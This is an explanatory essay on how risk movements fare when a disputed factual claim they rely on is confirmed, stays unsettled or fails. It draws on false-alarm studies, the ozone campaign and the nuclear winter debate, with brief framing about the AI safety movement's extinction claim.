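# What happens to risk movements whose public support rests on a disputed factual claim

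## What does it mean for a risk movement to rest on a disputed fact?

A risk movement consists of people and organizations who campaign for action against a danger they say is present or coming. Examples include the campaigns against ozone-destroying chemicals and genetically modified food, and the effort to fix the Y2K bug, which made older software misread the year 2000. A current example is the AI safety movement, which includes the researchers, organizations and campaigners who want action against severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control.

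Risk movements usually need the public to accept a factual claim, such as that certain gases destroy ozone or that smoke from burning cities would darken the sky for years. A disputed claim is one that a movement's case depends on and that informed people disagree about. The best-known example in AI safety is the extinction claim, which is that advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing all or nearly all people. A movement that relies on a disputed claim takes a risk, because evidence that emerges after the campaign has begun may contradict the claim. How much the movement loses if that happens depends on which part of the claim was wrong and why people supported the movement.

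### What people can dispute in a warning

Suppose a town engineer warns that the river will flood the lower streets and asks the council to build a wall. Some residents doubt that the danger exists because, they say, the dam upstream holds the water back. Others accept that a flood will come but dispute its size, expecting wet cellars rather than flooded streets. A third group disputes the timing, which matters because a flood this spring calls for a different budget than one sometime in the next century. A resident could also accept the engineer's whole forecast and still dispute the remedy, because the wall might fail or send the water into the next village.

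Real warnings have gone wrong at each of these points. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 warnings that critics had called needless. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists now generally agree that it does not do so in people, so the supposed danger did not exist. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture overestimated a real danger when it decided on a larger corn planting because it expected a crop disease to return. The disease did return, but it did far less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed.

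The argument over nitrites, the preservatives in bacon, was about the remedy. Nitrites can form carcinogens in the body, but they also stop the bacteria that cause botulism, so a ban would have replaced one risk with another. US regulators instead cut the permitted amount and required an additive that blocks the carcinogens from forming.

Disputes about timing differ from the others because a warning with a date can be proved wrong in public on a known day, without any new research. Leaving out the date protects the people who give the warning from this, but it also gives everyone else less reason to act now. In debates about AI, the dispute about timing is over timelines, forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The most common dispute about remedies is over a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to an activity. People who agree about the danger can disagree about whether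 a halt would reduce it.

### What support rests on

Suppose three residents vote for the wall. The first has studied the engineer's flood tables and believes them. The second has never seen the tables but trusts the engineer. The third wants the wall because it would keep builders off the river meadow, and would vote for it even if there were no risk of flooding. Together they form a coalition, meaning people or groups who back the same measure, possibly for different reasons.

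If new measurements show that the tables were wrong, the first resident loses the reason for their vote. The second resident's response will probably depend on how the engineer handles the mistake. The third has no reason to change sides. The three votes look alike from outside, so a campaign that only counts supporters will not know how many it could lose.

Support can also rest on several factual claims at once. Hansen and Tickner point out that American utilities began to retreat from building nuclear plants years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, though critics of precaution often blame the long halt in construction on exaggerated fear of accidents after it. By September 1974 utilities had delayed 57 of their 191 projects by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. Borrowing had become expensive, demand for electricity was growing more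 slowly than forecast, and nobody had settled what to do with the waste. Proof that accidents were rare would have answered only the objection about safety. This example concerns utilities' decisions more than a public movement, but predicting how a correction will affect a movement also requires knowing what else its support rests on.

There is some evidence for relying on trust in the messenger, though it may seem the weakest of these grounds. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University reviewed 31 public alarms about health and technology from 1948 to 1971 and judged that 18 were valid and 13 were not. According to the review in *Resources* of the resulting book, *True Warnings and False Alarms*, alarms that began as ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution proved true more often than those that began with a government agent or a citizens' group. The amount of news coverage was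 unrelated to whether an alarm was true. The sample is small, and Rachel Carson, who wrote about the pesticide DDT as a journalist and a citizen, is a famous exception. Still, it is reasonable for a resident who cannot read flood tables to ask who drew them up.

### False alarms, prevented harm and backlash

A false alarm is a warning that was not followed by the harm it named, whether or not the warning was reasonable when given. Hansen and Tickner count the American influenza scare of 1976 as one. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one of them died. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. An epidemic also seemed due according to two theories of the time, one that major epidemics came every eleven years and another that virulent strains returned after sixty or seventy. President Ford committed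 $135 million to vaccine for the whole population. About 40 million of 200 million Americans were vaccinated, the programme unintentionally caused some deaths, and the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner do not think Ford's decision was obviously wrong, even in hindsight, but they fault officials for how they handled dissent. The committee never properly discussed one adviser's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until the danger was clearer.

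In the crying-wolf effect, people respond less to warnings after earlier ones were not followed by harm. The publisher's summary of Mazur lists this among the harms of acting on a false warning: regulators lose credibility, and society handles the next risks less well. This is an expectation about how people behave, and it needs testing.

The preparedness paradox can be mistaken for reliance on a disputed fact. Successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed, so residents behind a sound flood wall see dry streets and wonder why they paid for it. The economist Alex Tabarrok describes a version of this in Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025). A critic of his work had cited 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as a predicted disaster that did not happen. Tabarrok replied that one reason it did not happen was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that cut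 the chemicals responsible.

Backlash is organized or public reaction against a movement, its policies or the experts it relied on. It can occur whether or not the movement made a mistake. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents and other evidence that some companies recruited respected scientists, media experts and politicians in advance to deny any hazard in their products, real or not. A backlash is therefore poor evidence that a claim was false.

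### Four fates of a claim

Four things can happen to a disputed claim as more evidence comes in. Research can confirm it, as it did with the claim that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. The claim can stay unsettled for decades, like the claim that nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter. The predicted harm can fail to appear after a large effort to prevent it, as with Y2K, so that people go on arguing over whether the effort averted the danger or the danger was never real. Or most experts can reject the claim, as they did with the claim that approved genetically modified foods damage health.

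Averted dangers and imaginary ones are hard to tell apart because in both cases nothing happens. Intelligence services call this the warning dilemma. As The Defense Post describes it, guards tighten security after a tip, no attack follows, and nobody can say whether the plotters gave up or the tip was worthless. Physical evidence can sometimes settle the question. If a river rose two metres against a town's flood wall, it will have left a mark showing that the wall saved the town. If the river never left its bed, the dry streets don't show that the wall did anything. Comparing the town with a similar one that built no wall would also help. But many dangers leave no such evidence, and sometimes there is no similar case to compare.

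The fate of a claim also depends on who judges it and how strict they are. Hansen and Tickner would call an alarm false only if scientists had at least "high confidence" that the danger was absent, which they put at 67 percent or more. Few suspected hazards meet that standard. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, they note, had listed just one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. By their standard, the question was still open for genetically modified organisms in 2013, and also for the American cranberry scare of 1959, an alarm over weedkiller on the fruit. The review in Resources calls the cranberry alarm false. Rejection by most experts is therefore weaker than proof that a suspected hazard is harmless, and a determined supporter can rely on that difference for a long time.

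### Why four cases are not a sample

Ozone, nuclear winter, Y2K and genetically modified food are all famous cases, which is a reason for caution in generalizing from them. People remember the ozone warning because it led to a treaty, and Y2K because the world's press covered the deadline. They forget warnings that were resolved by routine regulation or that faded before anyone refuted them. These four cases can therefore show that an outcome is possible and how it came about, but not how often it happens.

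The nearest thing to a systematic count is still the one that Hansen and Tickner made. They sorted their 88 supposed false alarms like this:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm raised, no regulation followed | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Remedy would create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
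| False alarm that led to regulation | 4 | Swine flu, 1976 |

They conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Critics replied that their definition of a false alarm predetermined this result. A commentary published by Cambridge Network, a British business association, objected that an alarm counted as false only if a government had acted on it and the authors themselves judged the scientific confidence to be high.

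That objection is serious for the study of movements. For example, a 1998 study of twelve children suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no link, and ten of the study's authors withdrew their support for the finding in 2004, but by then vaccination in Britain had fallen. The case is not among the four because no government restricted the vaccine, yet it is one of the most relevant cases for understanding how a mistaken warning affects public trust.

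Both samples are also skewed toward disputed warnings. The 88 cases are alarms that critics had already attacked, and most come from a few books. Mazur took the 31 cases from an earlier researcher, who had picked them because they were controversial. So neither 4 in 88 (about 5 percent) nor 13 in 31 (about 42 percent) is the share of all warnings that turn out false.

Other collections are even more one-sided. Pessimists Archive, backed by organizations that want to defend technological progress, gathers old newspaper clippings about fear of new inventions. It displays an endorsement from the investor Marc Andreessen, who uses the archive to present worry about AI as one more panic. The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies leaned the other way and contained only warnings that governments had ignored. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new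 research shows* reported that the volume's editors had looked for needless precautions and found no example strong enough to include, though they named Y2K, which is not among the 88, as a candidate for later study.

A list of failed predictions of the end of the world is weaker evidence against the next such prediction than it looks, because nobody would be left to compile the list if one had come true. *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2019) is a spreadsheet of 79 such forecasts by public figures. The paper that followed, *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021), noted that forecasts of this type are "observed only in their failure".

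Ben Landau-Taylor made the boldest recent generalization in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026). The essay argues that most people lose interest in a popular doomsday prediction after twenty or thirty years, usually without anyone having refuted it. The idea is plausible and worth testing, but the essay supports it with selected examples of failed predictions, and some of them may not have failed. Landau-Taylor credits ordinary industry with cleaning up pollution but also says that most wealthy countries made the cleanup compulsory, so those warnings may have faded because governments acted on them.

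People who work on AI risk have asked for a proper dataset of past alarms that would record, among other things, whether those giving the warning were building the technology themselves. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have produced one. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) collects episodes from the history of other technologies, but its compilers say they did not read all their sources thoroughly or check that they were representative. The closest recent work, *Techno-Optimism Archive* (2026), catalogues the opposite kind of error, promises in the historical press that a new technology would cure some social ill. A useful dataset would have to choose its warnings by a fixed rule, before anyone looked at how they turned out, and follow the people who gave them. The counts by Mazur and by Hansen and Tickner record whether a danger was real, but not whether the campaigners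 afterwards kept their supporters, their allies and the attention of governments.

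## What happened when the ozone warning was confirmed?

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned in the journal *Nature* that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would destroy part of the ozone layer. They were right, and the work later won them a share of a Nobel Prize. But nobody reported a large loss of ozone for eleven years, and for part of that time official estimates of the danger were shrinking. The campaign therefore had to continue while a true claim looked weaker after each expert review.

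### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins 10 to 15 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The Los Angeles Times (1986) gave the rule of thumb that each 1 percent loss of ozone increases ultraviolet light at the ground by about 2 percent. The newspaper also cited a 1982 report by the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government. The Academy expected each 1 percent loss to cause 12,000 to 30,000 additional cases of skin cancer.

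The gases in question were chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers liked them because they do not burn, are not very poisonous and react with almost nothing. That stability is also what makes them dangerous to ozone. Rain does not wash CFCs out of the air and nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so over some years the winds carry them up into the stratosphere. There they meet ultraviolet light strong enough to split them, which frees chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

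Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and a compound called chlorine monoxide. In the second, the chlorine monoxide loses its oxygen atom to a free oxygen atom, and the chlorine can then react with another ozone molecule. The chlorine is a catalyst, meaning it drives the reaction without being used up. One atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound such as hydrogen chloride.

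Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. Most of the harm from a can of hairspray sold in 1974 would therefore come decades later. The damage would continue long after production stopped, so a government that waited for visible ozone loss before acting could not avoid some further loss.

### The campaign against spray cans

Consumers acted before the federal government did. Spray cans accounted for more than half of CFC use, and shoppers could easily switch to roll-on deodorants or pump sprays that did the same job. In June 1975 S.C. Johnson, a large maker of household products, said it would remove CFCs from its sprays. Richard Benedick, who later led the American treaty negotiators, wrote in his history *Ozone Diplomacy* that the US market for spray cans had fallen by nearly two-thirds before any federal rule took effect.

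Officials disagreed about whether a theory was enough to act on. According to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*, Oregon became the first state to ban CFC sprays in June 1975. A month later, the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected a request for federal action from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, because the commission saw too little evidence of harm. In September 1976, the National Academy endorsed the Molina-Rowland hypothesis but advised the government to postpone regulation. The Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency still proposed phasing out CFC sprays the next month, and a federal ban followed in 1978.

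Chemical companies argued that the theory was unproven. Du Pont, the largest producer, said it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone, and that no such evidence existed. The companies could point to measurements. A 1981 paper, apparently from the industry and now in the archive of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), brings together three statistical studies of ozone readings from 1970 to 1979. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin, Princeton and Du Pont estimated changes of +0.8, +1.7 and +1.0 percent, with margins of error between 1.2 and 2 percentage points. Even the bottom of those ranges was a loss of only about half a percent.

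This was good evidence that no large global loss had happened yet, but poor evidence against the theory. Calculations in the same paper, which combined the effects of CFCs, carbon dioxide and jet aircraft, implied no significant change in total ozone until after 2000, so people who believed the theory should also have expected a flat record in the 1970s. The global averages also gave little information about Antarctica in spring, where the loss had already begun.

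### What happened while the estimates fell

The National Academy published four estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if it kept releasing CFCs at about current rates. The estimates changed a great deal over eight years, mainly because chemists kept remeasuring how fast the reactions in the stratosphere run.

| Academy report | Eventual loss of ozone | What governments did next |
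|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% | US agencies proposed, then adopted, the aerosol ban |
| 1979 | 16.5% | In 1980 the EPA proposed limits on all CFC production |
| 1982 | 5–9% | The EPA left its proposal on the shelf |
| 1984 | 2–4% | In 1985 a first ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention, set no limits |

The highest estimate, a 16.5 percent loss of ozone, drew doubts as soon as it appeared. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that the Academy's panel expected half of that loss within thirty years, while a British government report said such estimates were of doubtful significance because scientists understood so little. The British doubts look justified, since the Academy's estimate had fallen by at least three-quarters by 1984.

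Critics later made the 1984 report sound even more reassuring. *The Hole Story* (1992), an attack on ozone science in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, noted that by 1984 the Academy had allowed for an increase in total ozone. This is compatible with the loss of 2 to 4 percent, which was for CFCs alone. Modellers expected rising levels of other gases, such as methane and carbon dioxide, to add ozone and offset that loss.

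Regulation stalled over the same years. The EPA's 1980 proposal would have covered refrigerators, foams and solvents, where giving up CFCs was much harder than in spray cans. Producers and users formed a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose it. Du Pont wound down its search for substitutes. World production of CFCs, which had dropped after 1974, began to grow again as uses other than spray cans expanded.

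The falling estimates were one of several causes. Ronald Reagan won the presidency in November 1980 on a promise to cut regulation, and the new head of the EPA would probably have resisted the proposal even if the estimate had stayed at 16.5 percent. Many Americans also believed that the aerosol ban had dealt with the problem. The ban itself survived. Companies had already changed their products and had little reason to change them back. But the campaign could not take its next step, which depended on people still thinking the danger was large.

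### The discovery over Antarctica

In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, published readings from Halley, their station on the Antarctic coast. The readings showed that ozone overhead in October had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. According to RealClimate, a website run by climate scientists, the October average first fell below 200 Dobson units in 1983. That amount of ozone would form a layer two millimetres thick if brought down to ground level. NASA's ozone team had seen the same decline in satellite data and by December 1984 was confident enough to offer a paper to a conference to be held in August 1985, but the British team published first. The *New York Times* brought the word "hole" to the public that November.

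Nobody had predicted the Antarctic ozone hole. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), who both work at the NASA centre that handled the satellite data, call it a "black swan event" in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, meaning an improbable occurrence with no prior warning. Models had forecast a loss of a few percent, spread over the globe and over a century. The actual loss was many times greater, was confined to one region and one season, and was already happening. The discovery rescued the claim that CFCs destroy ozone, but it also showed that the forecasts had been badly wrong about how the destruction would occur.

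The missing part of the explanation was a thin cloud that forms in the stratosphere during the Antarctic winter, when a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air and the air becomes very cold. The stable chlorine compounds react with each other on the surface of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the gas into chlorine atoms. The second of the two reactions above hardly occurs, because free oxygen atoms are scarce this low in the stratosphere. Instead, chlorine monoxide molecules join in pairs, and sunlight breaks the pairs apart and frees the chlorine to react with ozone again. This cycle destroys the ozone within weeks.

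In 1986 the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the cloud reactions as the cause of the hole. Some scientists thought instead that a shift in the winds was lifting ozone-poor air from below, and others suspected nitrogen compounds produced at the peak of the solar cycle. To test these explanations, NASA flew a research aircraft from southern Chile into the hole in August and September 1987. As the plane entered the hole, chlorine monoxide rose steeply and ozone fell, as only Solomon's explanation required. The scientists announced this at the end of September, two weeks after twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol.

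### Why governments signed before the cause was settled

The negotiators relied on the older theory and on the fact that production was growing. Benedick wrote that they deliberately left the ozone hole out of the talks, since nobody could yet say what had caused it and a treaty based on it might have collapsed if the winds turned out to be responsible. The estimate of a loss of a few percent was based on steady emissions, but with growth of several percent a year the models produced much larger losses.

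They also had an agreed account of the science. Until the early 1980s, American, British, European and United Nations bodies issued separate reports with conflicting conclusions. For the 1985 international assessment, Robert Watson of NASA brought the main groups into a single review. Its modelling chapter, *Model Predictions*, from the US weather and oceans agency NOAA, still identified two CFCs as the principal threat to ozone, though scientists had also worried about aircraft exhaust and fertilizer over the previous dozen years. Edward Parson's history of the treaty, *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, gives this assessment much of the credit for getting negotiations moving, because governments could no longer pick the report that suited them.

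The hole very likely had some influence, since it was in the news throughout the talks and delegates would have known that the leading explanation was chemical. Still, the treaty's terms suggest that the negotiators expected to learn more. Developed countries would freeze their use of the main CFCs and halve it by the end of the century, and a panel of scientists would review the evidence at least every four years so that the parties could change the limits.

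### How much was due to being right

The claim was true and later confirmed, but that alone does not explain the outcome. The common explanation that CFCs were easy to replace is correct for spray cans but gets the order of events partly wrong for refrigeration. The main refrigeration substitutes were not yet on the market in 1987, and companies had dropped their research when they thought regulation was no longer coming. They resumed it together after the treaty. The 1989 scientific review, which NOAA hosts, drew on a joint study of the safety of substitutes sponsored by fifteen CFC producers.

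The problem was more manageable than most because only about fifteen companies mattered. A few producers can agree on a date for changing over, and a regulator can watch them all. But the industry was just as concentrated in 1982, when nothing was happening, so its concentration cannot explain why governments acted when they did.

The industry's change of position fits the timing better. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy came out in favour of international limits. An NRDC lawsuit was already pushing the EPA towards new rules for American companies, and a treaty would at least bind their European competitors too. Some critics see a commercial motive, since Du Pont could expect to earn more from patented substitutes than from a cheap commodity. Both motives may have played a part, but Du Pont could have acted on either without accepting that CFCs were doing serious harm.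 It accepted that in March 1988, after an international panel reported that ozone was also declining over the populated northern latitudes. Earlier that month Du Pont had refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs, but the new evidence changed its position, and within days of the report it announced that it would stop.

The parties could then revise the treaty in light of that evidence. Its original cuts would have let chlorine in the stratosphere keep rising. In London in 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They also created a fund to help poorer countries comply. They were still replenishing it in November 2026, when they agreed on $695 million for the next three years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Few countries would probably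 have signed a treaty that demanded a full phase-out in 1987, but without a procedure for revision, the treaty they did sign would have protected the ozone layer poorly, even though the warning behind it was true.

### The Arctic warning of 1992

After the ozone warning was confirmed, scientists issued another that did not come true. In the winter of 1991–92, an expedition of 80 observers flew over the far north, mostly from Maine and Alaska, to see whether an ozone hole could form there too. In January their instruments detected very high levels of chlorine monoxide, and a new satellite recorded the same. JPL's *UARS Shows High Ozone Depletion Over Populated Area* (1992), a release from the NASA laboratory that built the satellite's instrument, offered editors colour plots of the January readings.

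The scientists announced their findings in early February. Time's *The Ozone Vanishes* reported that NASA had brought the announcement forward by a month, and that ozone over parts of the northern United States, Canada, Europe and Russia might fall temporarily by as much as 40 percent. The magazine added that if no huge hole opened that year, one could easily open a year or two later. A headline could easily leave out that condition. Science News' *Northern Ozone Hole Deemed Likely* (1992) appeared on 8 February.

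Politicians responded within days. Senator Al Gore spoke of an ozone hole over Kennebunkport, the Maine town where President George H. W. Bush had a summer home. On 6 February the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster phase-out, and on 11 February Bush moved the American deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995.

No ozone hole appeared over the Arctic because the air over the pole warmed just in time to prevent a possibly significant loss, according to Physics Today's *Arctic Measurements Indicate the Chilly Prospect of Ozone Depletion* (1992). Chlorine levels were comparable to those of an Antarctic winter, but chlorine needs cold clouds to stay active into the spring. Physics Today noted that these clouds are less abundant and less persistent in the north than in the south. The follow-up in *Science*, by Kerr (1992), was titled *Ozone hole. Not over the Arctic-for now*.

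By the definition used here, this was a false alarm, though a reasonable one. The measurements were sound, and the warning was about what might happen if the cold lasted. The suggestion that a hole would soon form in any case was weaker. The Arctic did lose ozone on an Antarctic scale in the spring of 2011, after an unusually long cold winter, and again in 2020, but the first loss came nineteen years after the press conference rather than one or two.

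### How the skeptics used it

Ozone skeptics were active by 1992. Their most popular argument was that volcanoes and sea spray put far more chlorine into the air than CFCs do. They do, but nearly all of that chlorine dissolves in water and rains out before it reaches the stratosphere. Satellites have also measured more hydrogen fluoride in the stratosphere than volcanoes can supply, and the amount is consistent with the breakdown of CFCs.

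The Arctic episode gave critics of the ozone warning a better argument, because anyone could check it. In June 1992 Reason magazine presented the announcement as an attempt by NASA to protect its budget. It also cited the wild swings in the Academy's estimates, which were real too. The charge about motive is harder to sustain, because the expedition reported at the end of April that the danger had passed, and an agency that wanted only to frighten Congress would be unlikely to do that.

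Campaigners had meanwhile been citing the warning. The NRDC told readers that NASA had found regions "from the Arctic to the Caribbean" vulnerable to rapid ozone loss. But its case did not depend on that finding, because it also reported that average ozone over the United States had dropped by 3.5 to 5.5 percent since 1979. That drop had already been measured, so a mild Arctic spring could not change it.

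The skeptics had their best opportunity after Republicans won control of Congress in 1994. Representative Tom DeLay introduced a bill to repeal the CFC phase-out, and Representative John Doolittle introduced one to delay it. In September 1995 Dana Rohrabacher, who chaired a House science subcommittee, held a hearing on whether scientists had exaggerated the ozone threat. The failed Arctic forecast came up again as an example, and the physicist S. Fred Singer told the members that there was no scientific consensus on ozone depletion. Three weeks later Molina and Rowland won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry together with Paul Crutzen, whose work on smoke had helped start the debate over nuclear winter.

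Neither bill passed, and American production of CFCs for most uses ended on schedule that December. The false alarm does not seem to have damaged policy. Governments agreed on the faster Copenhagen timetable in November 1992, when everyone already knew that the Arctic hole had not appeared. They still had evidence from the Antarctic hole and the northern measurements, and by 1995 the large chemical companies had paid for new factories and did not want the old products back. A movement that relied only on the Arctic forecast would have been much more vulnerable when that forecast failed. The treaty's survival does not show whether the episode reduced trust in scientists among the public, and among conservatives in particular.

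### Recovery so far

Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of the controlled ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The hole still opens every year, and its size depends heavily on the weather. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring (NOAA, 2026), because an unusually strong polar vortex kept more of the air cold.

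Scientists can estimate how large the ozone hole would have been in the same weather with more chlorine in the air, so they can answer a skeptic who picks either year to prove a point. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, calculated that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. The ozone campaign has largely escaped the preparedness paradox because scientists can still compare the actual hole with the larger one that was prevented.

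The treaty's scientific panel has issued the executive summary of its new assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and the full report is due at the end of the year. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that in its 2022 assessment the panel expected ozone to return to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries kept to current policies. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that recovery could take up to a decade longer, partly because of debris from spacecraft and partly because factories leak ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty still lets them use as raw material.

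## What happened when the nuclear winter claim stayed unsettled?

Nuclear winter is a long period of cold and darkness that would follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked enough sunlight. Five American scientists announced the idea in 1983, and campaigners against nuclear weapons quickly adopted it. Nobody can test it without a nuclear war, whereas scientists found the cause of the ozone hole by flying an aircraft into it. More than forty years later, experts still disagree about how severe nuclear winter would be and whether a small war could cause it.

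### The steps from bombs to famine

A nuclear war would cause a worldwide famine by changing the climate only if six things happened in sequence. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviews the evidence on each. Congress ordered the review from the National Academies, which had also produced the shifting ozone estimates.

| Step | What would happen | Do experts dispute it? |
|---|---|---|
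| Weapons used | Countries attack cities, military sites or both | Yes. The number of weapons and the targets would depend on decisions made during the war |
| Cities burning | Heat and blast start fires, which may merge | Yes. Modern cities may burn differently from those of 1945, and rubble may smother a fire or feed it |
| Soot produced | Fires give off black carbon, which absorbs sunlight | Yes. The amount of soot from each ton of fuel is very uncertain |
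| Soot lofted | Hot air carries the soot above the weather | Yes. This is the main disagreement between recent studies |
| Cooling | High soot shades the ground for years | Partly. Experts agree that a lot of soot would cool the climate, but not on how much or for how long |
| Crop failure | Cold, darkness and drought reduce harvests | Partly. Harvests would suffer, but the number of deaths would also depend on trade, food stocks and how people behaved |

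How high the soot rises matters because rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere has almost no rain, so soot that gets there can stay for years and spread around the world. Sunlight also heats the soot, which warms the surrounding air and lifts the smoke higher. Much therefore depends on whether a burning city becomes a firestorm, a fire so intense that wind rushes in from all sides and a column of hot air carries the smoke upward.

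Small disagreements about the early steps can lead to very different forecasts. Reason's *Nuclear Winter*, a critical article from 1985, explained that the scientists behind the 1983 study had estimated the smoke by multiplying four numbers:

smoke = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × share of burned fuel that becomes smoke

If each of the four numbers multiplied together is twice as high as it should be, the result is sixteen times too high. The share of direct sunlight that gets through a layer of smoke is e^(−τ), where τ, the optical depth, is proportional to the amount of smoke overhead. When τ is 4, about 2 percent of the light gets through. With a tenth as much smoke, τ is 0.4 and about 67 percent gets through. Scientists who agree about how smoke blocks light can therefore disagree about whether noon would look like night, because their estimates of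 the smoke differ.

### The 1983 study

The nuclear winter idea came out of research on ozone. The environmental journal *Ambio* asked Paul Crutzen to write about the effects of nuclear war on the atmosphere for a 1982 special issue. According to Brian Martin's 1988 study of the controversy, published in *Science and Public Policy*, Crutzen and the chemist John Birks found that a war would do less harm to the ozone layer than people had feared, because countries had replaced their largest bombs with smaller ones. They then considered smoke, and their quick calculations suggested that it could absorb much of the midday sunlight.

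Richard Turco, Owen Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated how much this would cool the ground in a study known as TTAPS, after their initials. The work grew out of research on dust storms on Mars (Ichimasa, 2022, *Reassessing the “Nuclear Winter” Theory*). The dust absorbs sunlight high up, so the air warms while the ground below cools.

The main TTAPS scenario was a war with 10,400 explosions and a total yield equal to 5,000 megatons of TNT. The scientists estimated that it would produce 225 million tons of smoke. In their model, the average land temperature in the northern hemisphere fell to −23 °C within three weeks and took three months to rise above freezing.

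A second scenario drew even more attention because it used only 100 megatons, all on cities, and still produced two months below freezing. This made almost any nuclear war look like enough to cause a nuclear winter. But the scenario had 1,000 explosions over cities, about half as many as the main one, and TTAPS also assumed that these cities held twice as much fuel. Martin notes that many people misread it as 100 bombs on 100 cities. A more realistic 100-megaton attack would burn far fewer cities and probably cause little cooling.

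The model was simple even for its time. It was one-dimensional, so it calculated how light and heat move up and down through the air but left out winds and differences between places. In the model, smoke appeared all at once and covered the whole hemisphere evenly, although a real cloud would have gaps that let sunlight through. The model also omitted the heat stored in the oceans, which would keep coasts much warmer. TTAPS acknowledged the oceans' effect in the text, but its abstract and tables emphasized the extreme temperatures on land, which most readers remembered.

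### Sagan's campaign

The scientists announced their results explicitly to promote arms control, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022). They hoped governments would cut their arsenals if a nuclear attack would be suicidal even without retaliation. In April 1983 the organizers of a conference on the subject hired a public relations agency, and the campaign eventually cost $100,000.

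Sagan was the natural spokesman because he had presented the television series *Cosmos* and was one of the best-known scientists in America. On 30 October 1983 he introduced nuclear winter to the public in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine. More than 10 million Americans received it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. Sagan wrote that even a smaller war could be catastrophic and that "we have placed our civilization and our species in jeopardy." The conference opened the next day. The journal *Science* did not publish the TTAPS paper until 23 December, so for almost eight weeks most scientists who wanted to check the claim could read only the publicity.

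A companion paper in *Science* by the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and others, including Sagan, raised the possibility of human extinction. Martin objects that they never explained how everyone would die. Tasmania, for example, is a southern island with hydroelectric power and many sheep, so its people might well survive a failed harvest.

Sagan also wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that there was a threshold, somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads, below which a war could not cause nuclear winter, and that governments should reduce the world's arsenals below it. The threshold gave disarmament campaigners a definite target, but it relied heavily on a rough model, and later researchers rejected or qualified the idea of a sharp limit.

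### Critics and a milder forecast

Better models generally predicted less cooling. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate scientists who had worked on the question from early on, wrote that the likely result was closer to a "nuclear fall" than a nuclear winter. Both denied that they were rejecting the basic idea.

A nuclear fall could still kill a great many people. An international scientific committee reported in 1986 that cooling of a few degrees during the growing season, with 5 to 20 percent less sunlight, might expose one to four billion people to famine. The revision therefore weakened the extinction claim much more than the case for avoiding a nuclear war. But models from the early 1990s, which represented the oceans better, again predicted that land would cool by an average of 10 to 20 °C after a large war.

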